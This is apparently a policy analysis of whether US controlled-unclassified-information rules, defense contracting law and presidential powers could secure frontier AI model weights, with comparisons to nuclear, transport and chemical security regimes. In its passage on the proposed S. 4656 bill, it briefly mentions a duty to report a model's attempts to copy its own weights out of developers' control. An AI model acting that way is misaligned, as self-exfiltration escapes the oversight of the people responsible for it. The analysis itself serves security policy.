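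Under the June proposal, the FAR Council's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul* (2026), the supplement's requirements would apply only when an agency identifies them for a critical program or high-value asset. The weights of a powerful model built for an agency could well be a high-value asset, but an official would have to decide that they are and choose the requirements.

The ordinary standard, SP 800-171, also falls short on the scale in RAND's 2024 work on securing model weights. The scale has five security levels, and two of them are more demanding than the one that refers to SP 800-171.

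Mitch and colleagues reached a similar view in a 2025 RAND report, using a different method. They studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. Of their four options for AI, they expected only standards enforced under a new law to defend against nation-states. Under that law, regulators would inspect sites in person and could suspend a developer's operations. Independent government penetration testers would also try to break into the developer's systems.

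They rated an authorisation for selling to the government as "medium", partly because very strict requirements could deter developers from taking part. The same problem would probably limit the effect of CUI rules. The ratings are expert judgements, though, and don't measure how well any lab has resisted an attack.

### Stricter rules under a Specified category

A CUI Specified category could require much more, because the law behind it can set its own safeguarding rules. A law on weights could, for example, limit the number of complete copies, require two people to approve every transfer, or require hardware that makes the weights hard to extract.

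Almost all of the extra protection would then come from the new law. The CUI program would add a Registry entry, markings and default rules for whatever the law left out. A Specified label wouldn't guarantee strong security. If the law restricted who could see weights but set no rules for securing them, the moderate floor would still apply to the computers holding them.

### Weights on thousands of chips

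A contractor can often keep its CUI in a small, separate part of its network. This would be much harder for a lab that serves a designated model to the public. The largest models don't fit on one accelerator (a chip specialised for AI), so labs split the weights across many of them. Labs also run many copies of a model in several data centres. Every machine that stored or processed the weights would need CUI protection.

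The proposed contract rule would also require any cloud service that handles CUI to meet security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a baseline from the government's approval program for cloud services. A lab that rents computing from several companies would have to check each one, and some newer data centre businesses may never have sought federal customers.

Other rules would be easier to adapt. A weights file has no pages on which to put banners, but Part 2002 allows alternatives where ordinary marking is impractical, such as a warning on the login screen. Under the FAR Council's proposal, a laptop that only displays a remote desktop would be exempt if no CUI reached it beyond the screen image. Engineers could then work on a model from ordinary laptops while the weights stayed on protected servers. This arrangement would be sensible even without a CUI rule, because fewer machines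 would hold weights that someone could steal.

### Foreign engineers

CUI Basic has no general citizenship requirement. Part 2002's definition of a "foreign entity" covers foreign governments and organisations but doesn't mention individuals, so a French engineer at an American lab would not count as one. The engineer would need a lawful government purpose for access, just as an American colleague would.

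The designating agency can further restrict who may receive the information by adding a marking called a "limited dissemination control". One such marking bars foreign nationals. Recipients need the agency's permission to add these markings. A ban on foreign nationals might stop some spies, but it would also exclude many of the people who build and maintain the model, and it wouldn't stop an American employee from selling a copy.

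### Does a commercial product have a lawful government purpose?

Running a model for the agency that ordered it clearly serves a lawful government purpose, but such a purpose is much harder to find when a lab runs its model to help the public plan holidays or write software.

The lab could point to the second half of the definition, which covers activities within "the legal authorities of non-executive branch entities". Those entities include private companies, and selling access to a chatbot is legal, so perhaps it qualifies. But the regulation's example is state and local law enforcement, which suggests the drafters were thinking of public bodies using their official powers.

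The lab's reading would also defeat the point of designation. If any lawful business met the access test, the lab could share the weights with almost any American company that had a use for them. On the narrower reading, however, the lab's own staff might have no right to use the weights for the business that paid for them.

A new law could avoid the problem by expressly allowing commercial use and setting its own conditions for access, because a Specified authority's access rules replace the general ones. Without such a law, holders would be subject to Part 2002's general policy of encouraging access to CUI Basic by anyone who meets the conditions. That policy makes sense for a crime report that several police forces need, but weights are usually safest when as few people as possible have copies.

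### Does answering a question disseminate the weights?

Under Part 2002, authorised holders disseminate CUI when they "provide access, transmit, or transfer" it to other authorised holders by any means. A customer who sends a prompt receives text that the lab's computers produced with the weights, not the weights themselves. If answering the prompt counted as disseminating the weights, a lab could hardly offer a designated model to the public.

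The better view is therefore that serving a model doesn't disseminate its weights. Similarly, a statistics agency doesn't disclose people's confidential survey answers when it publishes an unemployment rate calculated from them.

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training an imitation on many of its answers, but the imitation would have different weights, so the competitor would not have obtained the file. An agency could still object that the answers reveal something about the model. The objection would be stronger if someone could calculate some of the actual weights from the answers. It would also be stronger for a model trained on CUI, because an answer might repeat a controlled document.

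A lab couldn't be sure officials would accept the narrower view, because the Commerce Department treated use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export in June 2026.

If the narrower view is right, CUI designation would protect the weights file but barely affect the public service. Someone who used the ordinary interface to get the model's help with a cyberattack would not break any CUI rule about the weights.

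### Penalties for mishandling

No general criminal law punishes people for mishandling CUI. Under Part 2002, agencies must apply the penalties that other laws set for particular categories, and agency heads may discipline their own staff where they already have the power to do so. A category for weights would carry a criminal penalty only if the law authorizing it created one. Someone who broke into a lab and stole weights could face prosecution for computer crime or trade secret theft whether or not the weights were CUI.

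The main risks for companies are commercial. The FAR Council removed language about contractor liability for CUI incidents from its proposal. Mayer Brown notes that the proposed rule specifies no penalties, but a company could still lose its contract, be barred from future ones or face a claim under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment, including by misstating their security.

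Coley GSA, a consultancy, reports that LOGZONE, a company with Navy contracts, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations about its compliance with SP 800-171. The allegations included a government assessment score of -170, compared with 110 for full compliance. The settlement made no finding of liability. That sum matters to a small supplier, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. Liability under the False Claims Act also requires a false claim or statement, so a lab that openly admitted its weaknesses might avoid it.

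### After a leak or an open release

If someone stole a designated model and posted it online, the weights would remain CUI, and the agency could not decontrol them to hide the leak. A contractor would still have to guard its copy, while members of the public could download the same file without breaking any CUI rule.

The reporting duty would be more useful. Under the proposed contract rule, a company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It would also have to determine what the intruder could have reached, reconstruct what happened, and preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Officials couldn't get stolen weights back, but they could warn likely targets and look for other labs with the same weakness. The latest draft no longer requires companies to report incidents that are only "suspected", so a lab with worrying signs but no proof could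 wait to report them.

By contrast, a deliberate release ends the controls if the holder publishes the CUI under procedures that the designating agency has authorised. A developer that wanted to publish designated weights would therefore need the agency's approval, while today it can publish private weights without asking. The agency couldn't reverse the release, because restoring the controls later wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

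### The case for a familiar floor

The best argument for using CUI rules is that they already exist. A new standard for weights could take years to write, and auditors would then have to learn it. SP 800-171 has been in use for more than a decade, and companies sell assessments against it.

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, offers an example of thorough checking. Polsinelli's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* describes the agency's January 2026 guide, which takes a supplier through five phases: prepare, document, assess, authorise and monitor. An independent assessor tests the supplier's system under a plan the agency has approved, and the agency then decides whether to authorise the system. Every quarter, the supplier must submit vulnerability scans and a review of access to shared drives.

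CUI rules would require a lab to find out which machines hold its weights and who can copy them, if it didn't already know. A lab with excellent security might learn little from the rules. But weights can sometimes be stolen without a highly skilled attacker, and even a modest standard can stop a careless mistake or a stolen password from exposing all of them.

### Paperwork and false assurance

Critics can answer that the rules produce more paperwork than security. In July 2026 the Defense Department suspended the next phase of its certification program, which would have required outside assessments for many more contractors. In its official statement, issued under the name Department of War, it cited "paralyzing costs", and Mayer Brown reports that it also cited a severe shortage of assessors. More than half of the respondents to its request for comments supported the pause, according to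 SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many had an obvious interest in lower costs, but the department's technology chief also wanted less reliance on checks made at a single point in time.

That criticism applies strongly to AI labs, which may add a data centre, a cloud supplier or a new way of serving models within months. An assessment done in the spring might not describe the systems that hold the weights in the autumn.

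The proposed contract rule would give civilian agencies little help in checking compliance. The FAR Council deleted a section on how the government would validate compliance, along with provisions on access to contractors' facilities and systems, and said that normal contract administration would be enough. An ordinary contracting officer is unlikely to know whether a lab could detect someone slowly copying terabytes of weights.

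The greater danger is that officials would treat compliance as proof that the weights were safe from foreign intelligence services. A lab could meet every requirement of SP 800-171 and still be an easy target for those services. If designating weights as CUI made Congress less willing to pass a stronger law, it could leave them worse protected in the long run.

### How well agencies follow the rules

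The Information Security Oversight Office asked 82 agencies about their progress on CUI as of the end of fiscal year 2024. Half had completed a CUI policy, 51% their physical protections and 41% the protection of their information systems. The deadlines were the end of 2020 for policies and the end of 2021 for both kinds of protection. Even the National Archives had not finished its policy. The office attributes some of the delay to the pandemic and to a 2022 White House review that led many agencies to wait for new rules.

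The average includes tiny bodies such as the Marine Mammal Commission. The departments leading the government's examination of frontier models are more relevant because they are likely to receive weights. Among them, the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, reported that its information systems were complete. The Treasury expected to finish in September 2025 and Homeland Security gave no date, though both may have finished since.

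Agencies reported these figures themselves, and Defense Department audits suggest treating them with some caution. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) warned that poor marking and training could cause both leaks and needless limits on sharing. The office's later memorandum, *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), notes that 48% of the 300 documents in that audit lacked the required box showing their CUI category and the responsible office. When parts of the department reviewed more than 74,000 of their own documents from 2023 and 2024, they reported that only 9% and 11% lacked the box.

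The auditors' sample was not statistical, so the 48% may not hold for the whole department, but the gap is large enough to matter. They also found signs that staff restricted sharing by habit. In a separate group of 12 document types that did have the box, eight were limited to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors. As of January 2026, seven of the eight recommendations that the 2023 audit made to the responsible under secretary were still open.

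Marking errors might matter less for weights, since an agency could label one set of files and the system that holds them. They would matter more for test results and modified versions, which could spread through an agency without anyone recognising them as CUI. A lab deciding whether to hand over its weights should worry most about the security of the agency's computers, and agencies reported the least progress on protecting information systems.

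## Could the executive branch extend CUI rules to private weights without Congress?

The executive branch could create a CUI category for model weights without Congress, but the category would cover only weights that already have a link to the government. It could also rewrite the definition of CUI to include private weights, but that would not require companies to protect them. Federal purchasing could cover more, because an agency can make securing a lab's private weights a condition of a contract without calling them CUI. However, a lab that doesn't want federal business can decline the contract.

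### How a category gets into the Registry

An agency that wanted a "model weights" category would follow a procedure that comes partly from Executive Order 13556 and partly from sections 2002.8, 2002.10 and 2002.12 of Part 2002:

1. The agency's senior official for CUI submits to ISOO the law, regulation or government-wide policy that the agency wants to rely on, unless the Registry already includes it.
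2. ISOO consults the agencies that the category would affect, along with representatives of the public, state and local governments, and the private sector.
3. ISOO approves the category and publishes it in the Registry with its marking and a citation to the authority. The category takes effect on publication.
4. Agencies may then designate particular files under it.

ISOO has less discretion than these steps suggest. Under the order, which the National Archives carries out through ISOO, it can't reject unclassified information that already requires controls under a valid authority. It can settle overlaps between categories and choose the markings. Disputes it can't resolve with an agency can go to the President through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). ISOO has been trying to shorten the list of categories, and at one point projected cutting nine privacy categories to two or three.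 It might therefore put weights in a shared entry with other company secrets, but wanting a shorter list would not be a reason to leave them out.

A CUI category can be based on a government-wide policy instead of a statute. The National Archives' entry for Operations Security, which covers unclassified details that could reveal the planning of sensitive government activities, cites only a presidential memorandum, NSPM 28. In September guidance to agencies, ISOO (2026) gave an OMB memorandum as another example of such a policy. The President could therefore sign a memorandum telling agencies to protect any unpublished model weights they hold, and ISOO could list a category based on it. This might take weeks, whereas a new law could take years.

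There is some precedent for creating a CUI category before a written authority for it exists. The National Archives' *CUI Registry* page lists a May 2013 notice on provisional approval of proposed categories. Nextgov's *NARA preps for new info control rules* (2015) reports that officials writing the CUI rules learned that federal law enforcement protected some investigative information, including informants' identities, more by custom than by rule. The National Archives worked on a provisional category for it. But a provisional category would be a weak basis for controlling something as contested as model weights, and it would still cover only the government's own files.

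### What a weights category could do

A category for weights would be worth having even with this limit. An official who receives a set of weights now has to work out whether a trade secrets law, an export rule or a military use justifies controlling it, so two agencies could reach different answers about identical files. With a single category, both agencies would apply the same marking and rules.

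The presidential memorandum could also require stricter security for weights than the CUI program's default, because a Specified category can have its own safeguards. Agencies could then write those safeguards into contracts with companies that train models for them.

A CUI Registry category for model weights would not cover private weights, because a category applies only to information that already meets the definition of CUI. A lab's own model would match the category's description but lack the required link to the government, just as a family's tax records at home match a Registry category without being CUI.

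The presidential memorandum could not impose a duty on the lab either. *NSPM 28 Requirements*, a list from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, shows that such a memorandum assigns its tasks to agencies. ISOO likewise ended its September guidance by noting that the guidance does not bind the public, except where law or regulation authorises it or a contract provides for it.

### Rewriting the order and the definition

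The President could try to remove the limit itself by changing what counts as CUI. The President would have to amend Executive Order 13556, which covers unclassified information "throughout the executive branch", and the National Archives would have to amend Part 2002 to match. Deleting the exclusion for private information from Part 2002 would not be enough, because the main definition would still require a link to the government.

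An amendment to the CUI definition would need careful wording. If the National Archives removed the required link to the government for everyone, the definition might again appear to cover hospitals' patient files, as its 2015 draft did. A narrower amendment could add only the weights of covered frontier models, wherever they are.

But the new definition would have little effect on a lab, because section 2002.1(f) applies Part 2002 to outsiders only through agreements. The National Archives could delete that provision too, but it would then need the power to regulate companies directly. The eCFR cites no statute as authority for Part 2002, only Executive Order 13556. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court explained that an agency's power to make rules with the force of law must come from Congress. An executive order can't give the National Archives that power unless the President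 already has it.

The executive branch could still use an amendment to settle questions about information that does have a link to the government. It could say whether an agency "possesses" encrypted weights that it can't read, or when training on CUI makes a model's weights CUI. It could also confirm that when a lab gives an agency a copy of its weights, the lab's original stays outside the program. Labs would probably welcome that confirmation, since it would remove a reason to refuse government testing.

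### Presidential power over private property

An executive order is mainly an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can affect companies, sometimes severely, but only if a statute or the Constitution gives the President power over them.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the production of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, found no statute that allowed the seizure. He also rejected the argument that Truman's power as commander in chief let him take private property to keep factories running.

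Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a President has the most power when Congress has authorised the action and the least when the action goes against Congress's will. If Congress has been silent, the President's power is uncertain and may depend on events. Truman's case was weak under this test because in 1947 Congress had considered giving the government a similar power to seize factories and decided against it.

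An order telling every lab to protect its weights would probably fall into the uncertain area. Congress legislated on weight security in section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, but only for companies that work with the Defense Department. A lab could argue that Congress meant to leave other companies out. The government could reply that a law about defense purchasing is no evidence of what Congress wanted for other companies. The government's argument is stronger, but it would establish only that Congress had been silent, and the government would still have to find a power in the Constitution to issue the order.

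The executive branch's best argument would be that security rules are much less drastic than seizure, since the lab would keep its model and its profits. The rules would also be aimed at foreign espionage, which is closer to the President's traditional responsibilities than the wage dispute that led Truman to seize the steel mills. A court might find this persuasive in an emergency. But Truman also cited a war, and permanent rules for storing commercial property look a lot like legislation.

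Presidents control classified information partly under their own constitutional powers, but Executive Order 13526 allows classification only of information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Classification therefore requires a link to the government, as CUI does, even though classified information is much more sensitive. It would be strange if the President had more power over a company's unclassified files.

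Enforcement is also a problem, because the President can't create a crime or a fine by executive order. If a lab ignored an order that rested on no statute, officials would have to ask a court to enforce it, and the court would ask what authority the President had to issue it.

### What section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out

Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing of frontier models. In the Federal Register text, section 3(c) states that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This wording is narrower than a promise not to extend CUI rules to private weights.

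"This section" means section 3, which contains the testing program, so officials can't use that program as their authority for a licensing system. But section 3(c) doesn't stop an agency from requiring licences under another law, and section 5(a) confirms that the order doesn't impair powers that agencies have by law. Commerce could therefore order Anthropic to get an export licence ten days later without breaching section 3(c).

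Section 3(c) also covers only requirements to get permission. A rule that labs must encrypt their weights and check who copies them would not be a licensing requirement, and storage is not on the section's list of activities. The provision therefore doesn't cover most of what a weight security rule would contain.

None of this gives the government the power to write such a rule. The order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but a policy only gives the government a reason to use powers it already has. The order shows what this administration wanted in June 2026, but it is weaker evidence of what a President may do. Section 3(c) also gives labs little legal protection, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and a President can replace it at any time.

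### Emergency and defense-production powers

Congress has already given Presidents some broad economic powers, and two statutes are the most likely candidates for use on weights.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President regulate or block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act could support an order that stops a lab from selling its weights to a foreign buyer, though it exempts many exports of "informational materials", and lawyers would argue about whether weights qualify. It is a poor basis for a rule about how an American company stores its own files in the United States. The government might point to a lab's foreign shareholders as the foreign interest, but that reading would extend an emergency power over foreign dealings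 to much of American business.

The Defense Production Act has a closer connection to weights. In October 2023, President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of certain powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cyber protection the weights had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it shows that a President can at least claim the power to ask every large developer about its security, whether or not the developer has federal customers. This was only a reporting requirement, though, so a lab with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately.

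The act also lets the President make companies accept and prioritise contracts necessary for national defense. An aggressive administration might order a lab to accept a contract that includes security terms for its weights. This would be risky because the power is ordinarily used to get goods and services to the government sooner, and a court might ask whether the government really needed the model or only wanted to regulate the lab. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically, so any system that depended on them could lapse.

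### Security terms in federal contracts

A simpler option is for the government to require better security in its contracts with companies that want to sell to it. It can't base that requirement on the CUI program, because sections 2002.14(h) and 2002.22(b) limit what agencies may demand of contractors that handle CUI.

Those limits don't apply to private weights, so an agency could negotiate a separate clause stricter than the CUI rules. It would need to base the clause on its purchasing powers or on a statute about AI security. Section 1513 is such a statute, so the Defense Department can act without waiting for another law.

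### Whom section 1513 covers

Once the department has written its security framework for AI, section 1513 requires it to add the framework's practices to the defense purchasing rules or "take other similar action". According to AGORA's copy of the text, the framework covers the weights, source code and training data of any AI system the department acquires, and details of the methods used to develop it.

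The section binds companies through "a contract or other agreement" with the department. The words "or other agreement" matter because some of the department's largest AI awards are prototype agreements, which are exempt from most purchasing rules. The section would also bind a cloud company that only stores a model for the department.

The section applies whether or not the weights are CUI. If the department acquires a commercial model and the lab uses the same weights to serve the public, the framework could require the lab to protect those weights. This is the closest current law comes to a federal security standard for a lab's private weights.

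Section 1513 has two notable gaps. First, if the department only buys access to a model, it is unclear whether the department has "acquired" the system. It probably has, because the references to deployment and hosting suggest that Congress had hosted services in mind. The second gap is harder to close by interpretation. A lab's most valuable weights may belong to a model that it hasn't released and the department hasn't bought. Section 1513 would not cover those weights, even if they sat in the same data centre as a covered model, though in practice the lab might protect both in the same way.

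Other parts of the same act are less relevant to private labs. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1512 as a security policy for AI systems the department uses. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. That guidance could help any lab, but it wouldn't by itself be binding.

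### Slow progress

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring point out that the department's certification program for contractors, CMMC, also began with a provision in the annual defense act for fiscal 2020 and took years to come into effect.

The department also has to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this duty with a January strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They expect the department to favour speed and think Congress may need to keep checking that it takes the risks seriously. Their prediction rests on one memo, but the lack of a deadline makes it easy for the department to put the work off. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public framework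 under section 1513, and it is unclear whether Congress received the June update.

### The pause in certification

The framework is also supposed to build on CMMC, but the department's July suspension halted the outside certification phase due to begin on 10 November 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that the suspension covers Level 2 assessments by private assessors and Level 3 assessments by the government. Officials must remove these requirements from current solicitations and contracts for the time being.

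Losing Level 3 matters most for weights, because at that level government assessors would have checked how well contractors could resist foreign intelligence services.

The pause removes most of the outside checking, but contractors still have to follow the underlying security rules. Mayer Brown reports that self-assessments remain in force, along with the standard defense clause on protecting information and reporting incidents, and that the department plans to carry out some assessments itself.

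The department's reasons don't apply well to frontier labs. In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says the costs fall especially on small businesses and drive them away from defense work. A lab that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford an assessor. The department could reasonably make certification easier for a small machine shop while keeping it strict for a company that holds the weights of a leading model.

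The Defense Department hasn't decided what will replace the suspended phase of CMMC. SC Media reported in September that officials were working through more than 1,100 industry responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and were also looking at complaints about inconsistent CUI marking. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps by late October. Officials writing the AI framework must either wait for the result or build on a program that may soon change. The pause does not suspend section 1513, which calls for them to use CMMC only as far as feasible.

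### A duty to report stolen weights

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), would add a reporting duty for labs that supply the Defense Department. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee.

The bill would make the department put a clause in its contracts with companies that provide frontier models, requiring them to report the theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours of discovering it. Companies would also have to report attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of their control, and credible evidence of attempted theft or of serious weaknesses that could allow it. The department would have seven days to notify Congress.

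The clause would apply to any model the contractor develops, trains, fine-tunes, hosts or provides, not only the one the department uses. A lab that sold the department an older model would therefore have to report the theft of an unreleased one. In this respect the bill is broader than section 1513. The department would also have to add the clause to existing contracts within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

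However, the bill sets no standard for protecting weights, so its effect on security would be indirect. A lab that expects to explain a theft to the Pentagon and Congress may take more care to prevent one. The Pentagon could try to negotiate a similar clause now without waiting for the bill, but a lab would find it easier to refuse a request than a requirement from Congress.

### How far a President can push contractors

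Section 1513 concerns defense work. To put similar terms in every agency's contracts, the President would probably have to rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets him set policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. Courts have disagreed for decades about how much that allows.

In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed President Carter to make large contractors follow wage and price guidelines because it found a close enough connection between holding down prices and economical purchasing. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court rejected President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers because the order conflicted with federal labour law.

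Several courts took a stricter view when President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, one of the regional appeals courts, held that the act lets a President make the government's purchasing more efficient but not regulate contractors' staff to make the contractors more efficient. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits also ruled against the mandate.

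Courts split again over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit in 2024 and the Fifth Circuit in 2025 sided with the government, but a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 2024 that the President had exceeded his power. The Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the question.

A clause on weight security has a stronger legal case than the vaccine mandate did. The government has an obvious interest in the security of products it relies on, and protecting a model's weights is part of getting what it paid for. An adversary that stole the weights of a model agencies use could study them privately for ways to mislead the model, and the agencies might have to replace it.

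The argument weakens as the clause covers things less related to the purchase. Suppose an agency buys a lab's chatbot for writing letters, and the contract requires the lab to protect every model it owns to the standard of a military network. A court might well conclude that the President was using a small purchase as an excuse to regulate the AI industry. The safest clause would cover only the models that agencies use and the systems that store them.

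### Labs that don't sell to the government

None of these terms would bind a lab with no federal contracts. It could raise money from investors, sell to businesses and consumers, and choose how securely to keep its weights, subject to other laws. The terms also would not bind a lab that spends years on research before selling anything, even if its model were the most powerful in the world.

Some labs that do have government users might also fall outside section 1513. Agencies can get access to a model through a cloud company, which would then have the agreement with the department. The lab would be covered only if it had its own agreement. The department could require the cloud company to pass the security terms on to the lab, but it would have to include that requirement in the rules.

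Crowell & Moring expects the department's requirements to influence companies beyond defense, because the department buys so much that its rules can become the industry's normal practice. That is plausible for security products and for labs that hope to win federal customers later. Labs that see heavy security as a burden their rivals don't bear are less likely to adopt the requirements.

Stricter terms could even lead labs to give up government contracts, since the most demanding protections for weights would cost far more than a CMMC assessment. The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms suggests that labs also have other reasons to leave. If a lab leaves, the government loses access to the model and its say over how the lab protects the weights.

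## Which laws already control unclassified information in private hands?

Congress has ordered private companies to protect unclassified information that they wrote themselves and keep on their own premises, whether or not they sell anything to the government. It has done this to secure nuclear plants, transport and, until 2023, chemical plants. Each law applies directly to the companies, and the CUI program governs only the government's copies of the information. Two other laws go further and control technology that private inventors develop.

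Most of these laws protect security plans, which few people ever need to see. Weights are a valuable product that a lab runs all day for paying customers, so a law on weights could borrow only some features of these laws.

### Three laws about security details

- **Safeguards Information** is detailed information about how a nuclear site protects its radioactive material and vital equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, controls it under 42 USC 2167.
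- **Sensitive Security Information** comes from security work in aviation, shipping and surface transport. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, controls most of it under 49 USC 114(r).
- **Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information** describes the weaknesses and defences of plants that hold dangerous chemicals. Homeland Security controlled it under 6 USC 623 until that section lapsed.

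| | Safeguards Information | Sensitive Security Information | Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Disclosure would significantly raise the risk of theft or sabotage | Disclosure would harm transport security, invade privacy or reveal trade secrets | The document is a vulnerability assessment, site security plan or related record |
| Who decides | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mainly TSA | Homeland Security |
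| Who is bound | Anyone who produces, receives or acquires it | 14 listed groups, including airports, airlines and their staff | Anyone with a need to know, or who obtains it and should realise what it is |
| Security | Locked containers, background checks, isolated computers | "Reasonable steps", including locked storage | "Reasonable steps", including a container such as a safe |
| Penalties | Civil penalties, and prison for wilful violations | Civil penalties and orders to retrieve the information | The same, but unenforceable since 2023 |
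| CUI Registry | Specified | Specified | Specified |

These laws generally control whole types of document, so an official doesn't have to review each document. TSA's transport regulation, *49 CFR 1520*, lists 16 types, from airlines' security programs to the test scores of airport screeners. A document of a listed type is Sensitive Security Information unless TSA decides otherwise in writing. Automatic control would suit weights better than item-by-item CUI designation, because no official could examine every version of a model that a lab saves during training.

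### An airport's security plan

A large commercial airport must have a TSA-approved security program, which the airport's own staff write. The program might describe which doors lead to secure areas, who may use them and what guards do when an alarm sounds.

Under Part 1520 of the transport rules, an airport's security plan is Sensitive Security Information, and the airport's operator is among those who must protect it. The operator must mark every page, lock the plan away when nobody is using it, and show it only to covered people who need to know. It must tell the government promptly if the plan leaks, and destroy its copies when it no longer needs them for security work. Homeland Security can penalise an operator that breaks these rules, or order it to get the information back.

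The copy of the plan that the airport sends to TSA is CUI. Because the category is Specified, TSA's staff follow the handling rules in Part 1520. The airport's original probably isn't CUI, because the airport also needs the plan to run its own buildings. An official could still argue that the airport wrote it "for" the government, since TSA demanded it. Part 1520 binds the airport either way.

A similar law on model weights would require a lab to guard its own weights, and an agency with a copy would treat that copy as CUI. The law would not have to change the definition of CUI.

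Congress left most of the detail to TSA. Section 114(r) of title 49 of the U.S. Code directs the agency's administrator to prohibit the disclosure of information "obtained or developed in carrying out security" if the administrator decides that disclosure would cause one of the harms listed in the statute. TSA then specified who is covered and what their duties are. The National Archives has no comparable power over AI labs.

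### The stricter nuclear rules

Section 2167 of the U.S. Code covers the detailed measures that a licensed site, or one applying for a licence, uses to guard and track nuclear material. It also covers the location of certain vital equipment and the measures that protect it. The section applies to nuclear material "by whomever possessed", including material in private hands.

The nuclear rule covers more people than TSA's does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* requires any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" the information to protect it. On its face, that includes a stranger who buys a stolen security plan. TSA's list includes people with a recognised need to know, but it doesn't obviously include someone who finds a leaked airport plan online. A law on model weights based on the nuclear rule could therefore forbid members of the public to keep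 or share leaked weights, which the CUI rules can't do.

The nuclear rules also require more security. Staff need a background check and a reason to see the information, and the U.S. Code provides for taking their fingerprints. They must keep documents in locked containers and use computers that are not connected to any network unauthorised people can reach. Some smaller reactors with less dangerous material follow lighter rules, and the Commission can order any holder to do more.

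The Commission can impose a civil penalty on anyone who breaks the rules, whether or not they hold a licence. A wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

Congress put limits on this power:

- The Commission must apply the minimum restrictions needed and must find that disclosure could have a "significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or national security.
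- It must invite public comment before it issues a regulation, though it may also act by order.
- It can't use the act to stop people from disclosing the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments, or to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress.
- For each new regulation or order, it must send Congress a report that justifies the restriction and sets out alternatives.
- Courts can review its decisions about what the section covers.

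Under a neighbouring section, the Commission can restrict information only where a law gives it that power. Congress evidently worried that an agency in charge of dangerous technology would try to keep too much secret. The same worry would apply, perhaps more strongly, to an agency in charge of frontier models, because many outside researchers want to study how the models behave.

### When the chemical law lapsed

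Homeland Security began regulating high-risk chemical plants in 2007. A plant that held more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to report it. The department placed each plant it judged to be high-risk in one of four tiers, and the plant then had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains that plans had to meet 18 standards, covering subjects such as perimeter security, staff vetting and incident reporting. The department told plants what to achieve but did not prescribe particular measures.

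The resulting documents would have been very useful to a terrorist. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) therefore controlled them whether the plant or the government held them. The U.S. Code (2023) was stricter in enforcement proceedings, where it required the documents to be treated as if they were classified. A lawyer in such a case might therefore need a background check to read a plan that the plant manager could keep in an office safe.

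Congress let the program expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a motion to take up the bill just before the Senate left for its recess. In a floor speech, he argued that the program burdened businesses and duplicated the work of other agencies. A 2021 Government Accountability Office review partly supported the second point, finding some duplication between the chemical program and six others.

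The lapse ended the duties of private holders, but the government's own files are still controlled. CISA, the Homeland Security agency that ran the program, states in *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* that it can't enforce the regulations or make plants carry out their security plans. It still "expects" people who hold the information to protect it, but a plant that published its own plan would probably face no penalty under the program.

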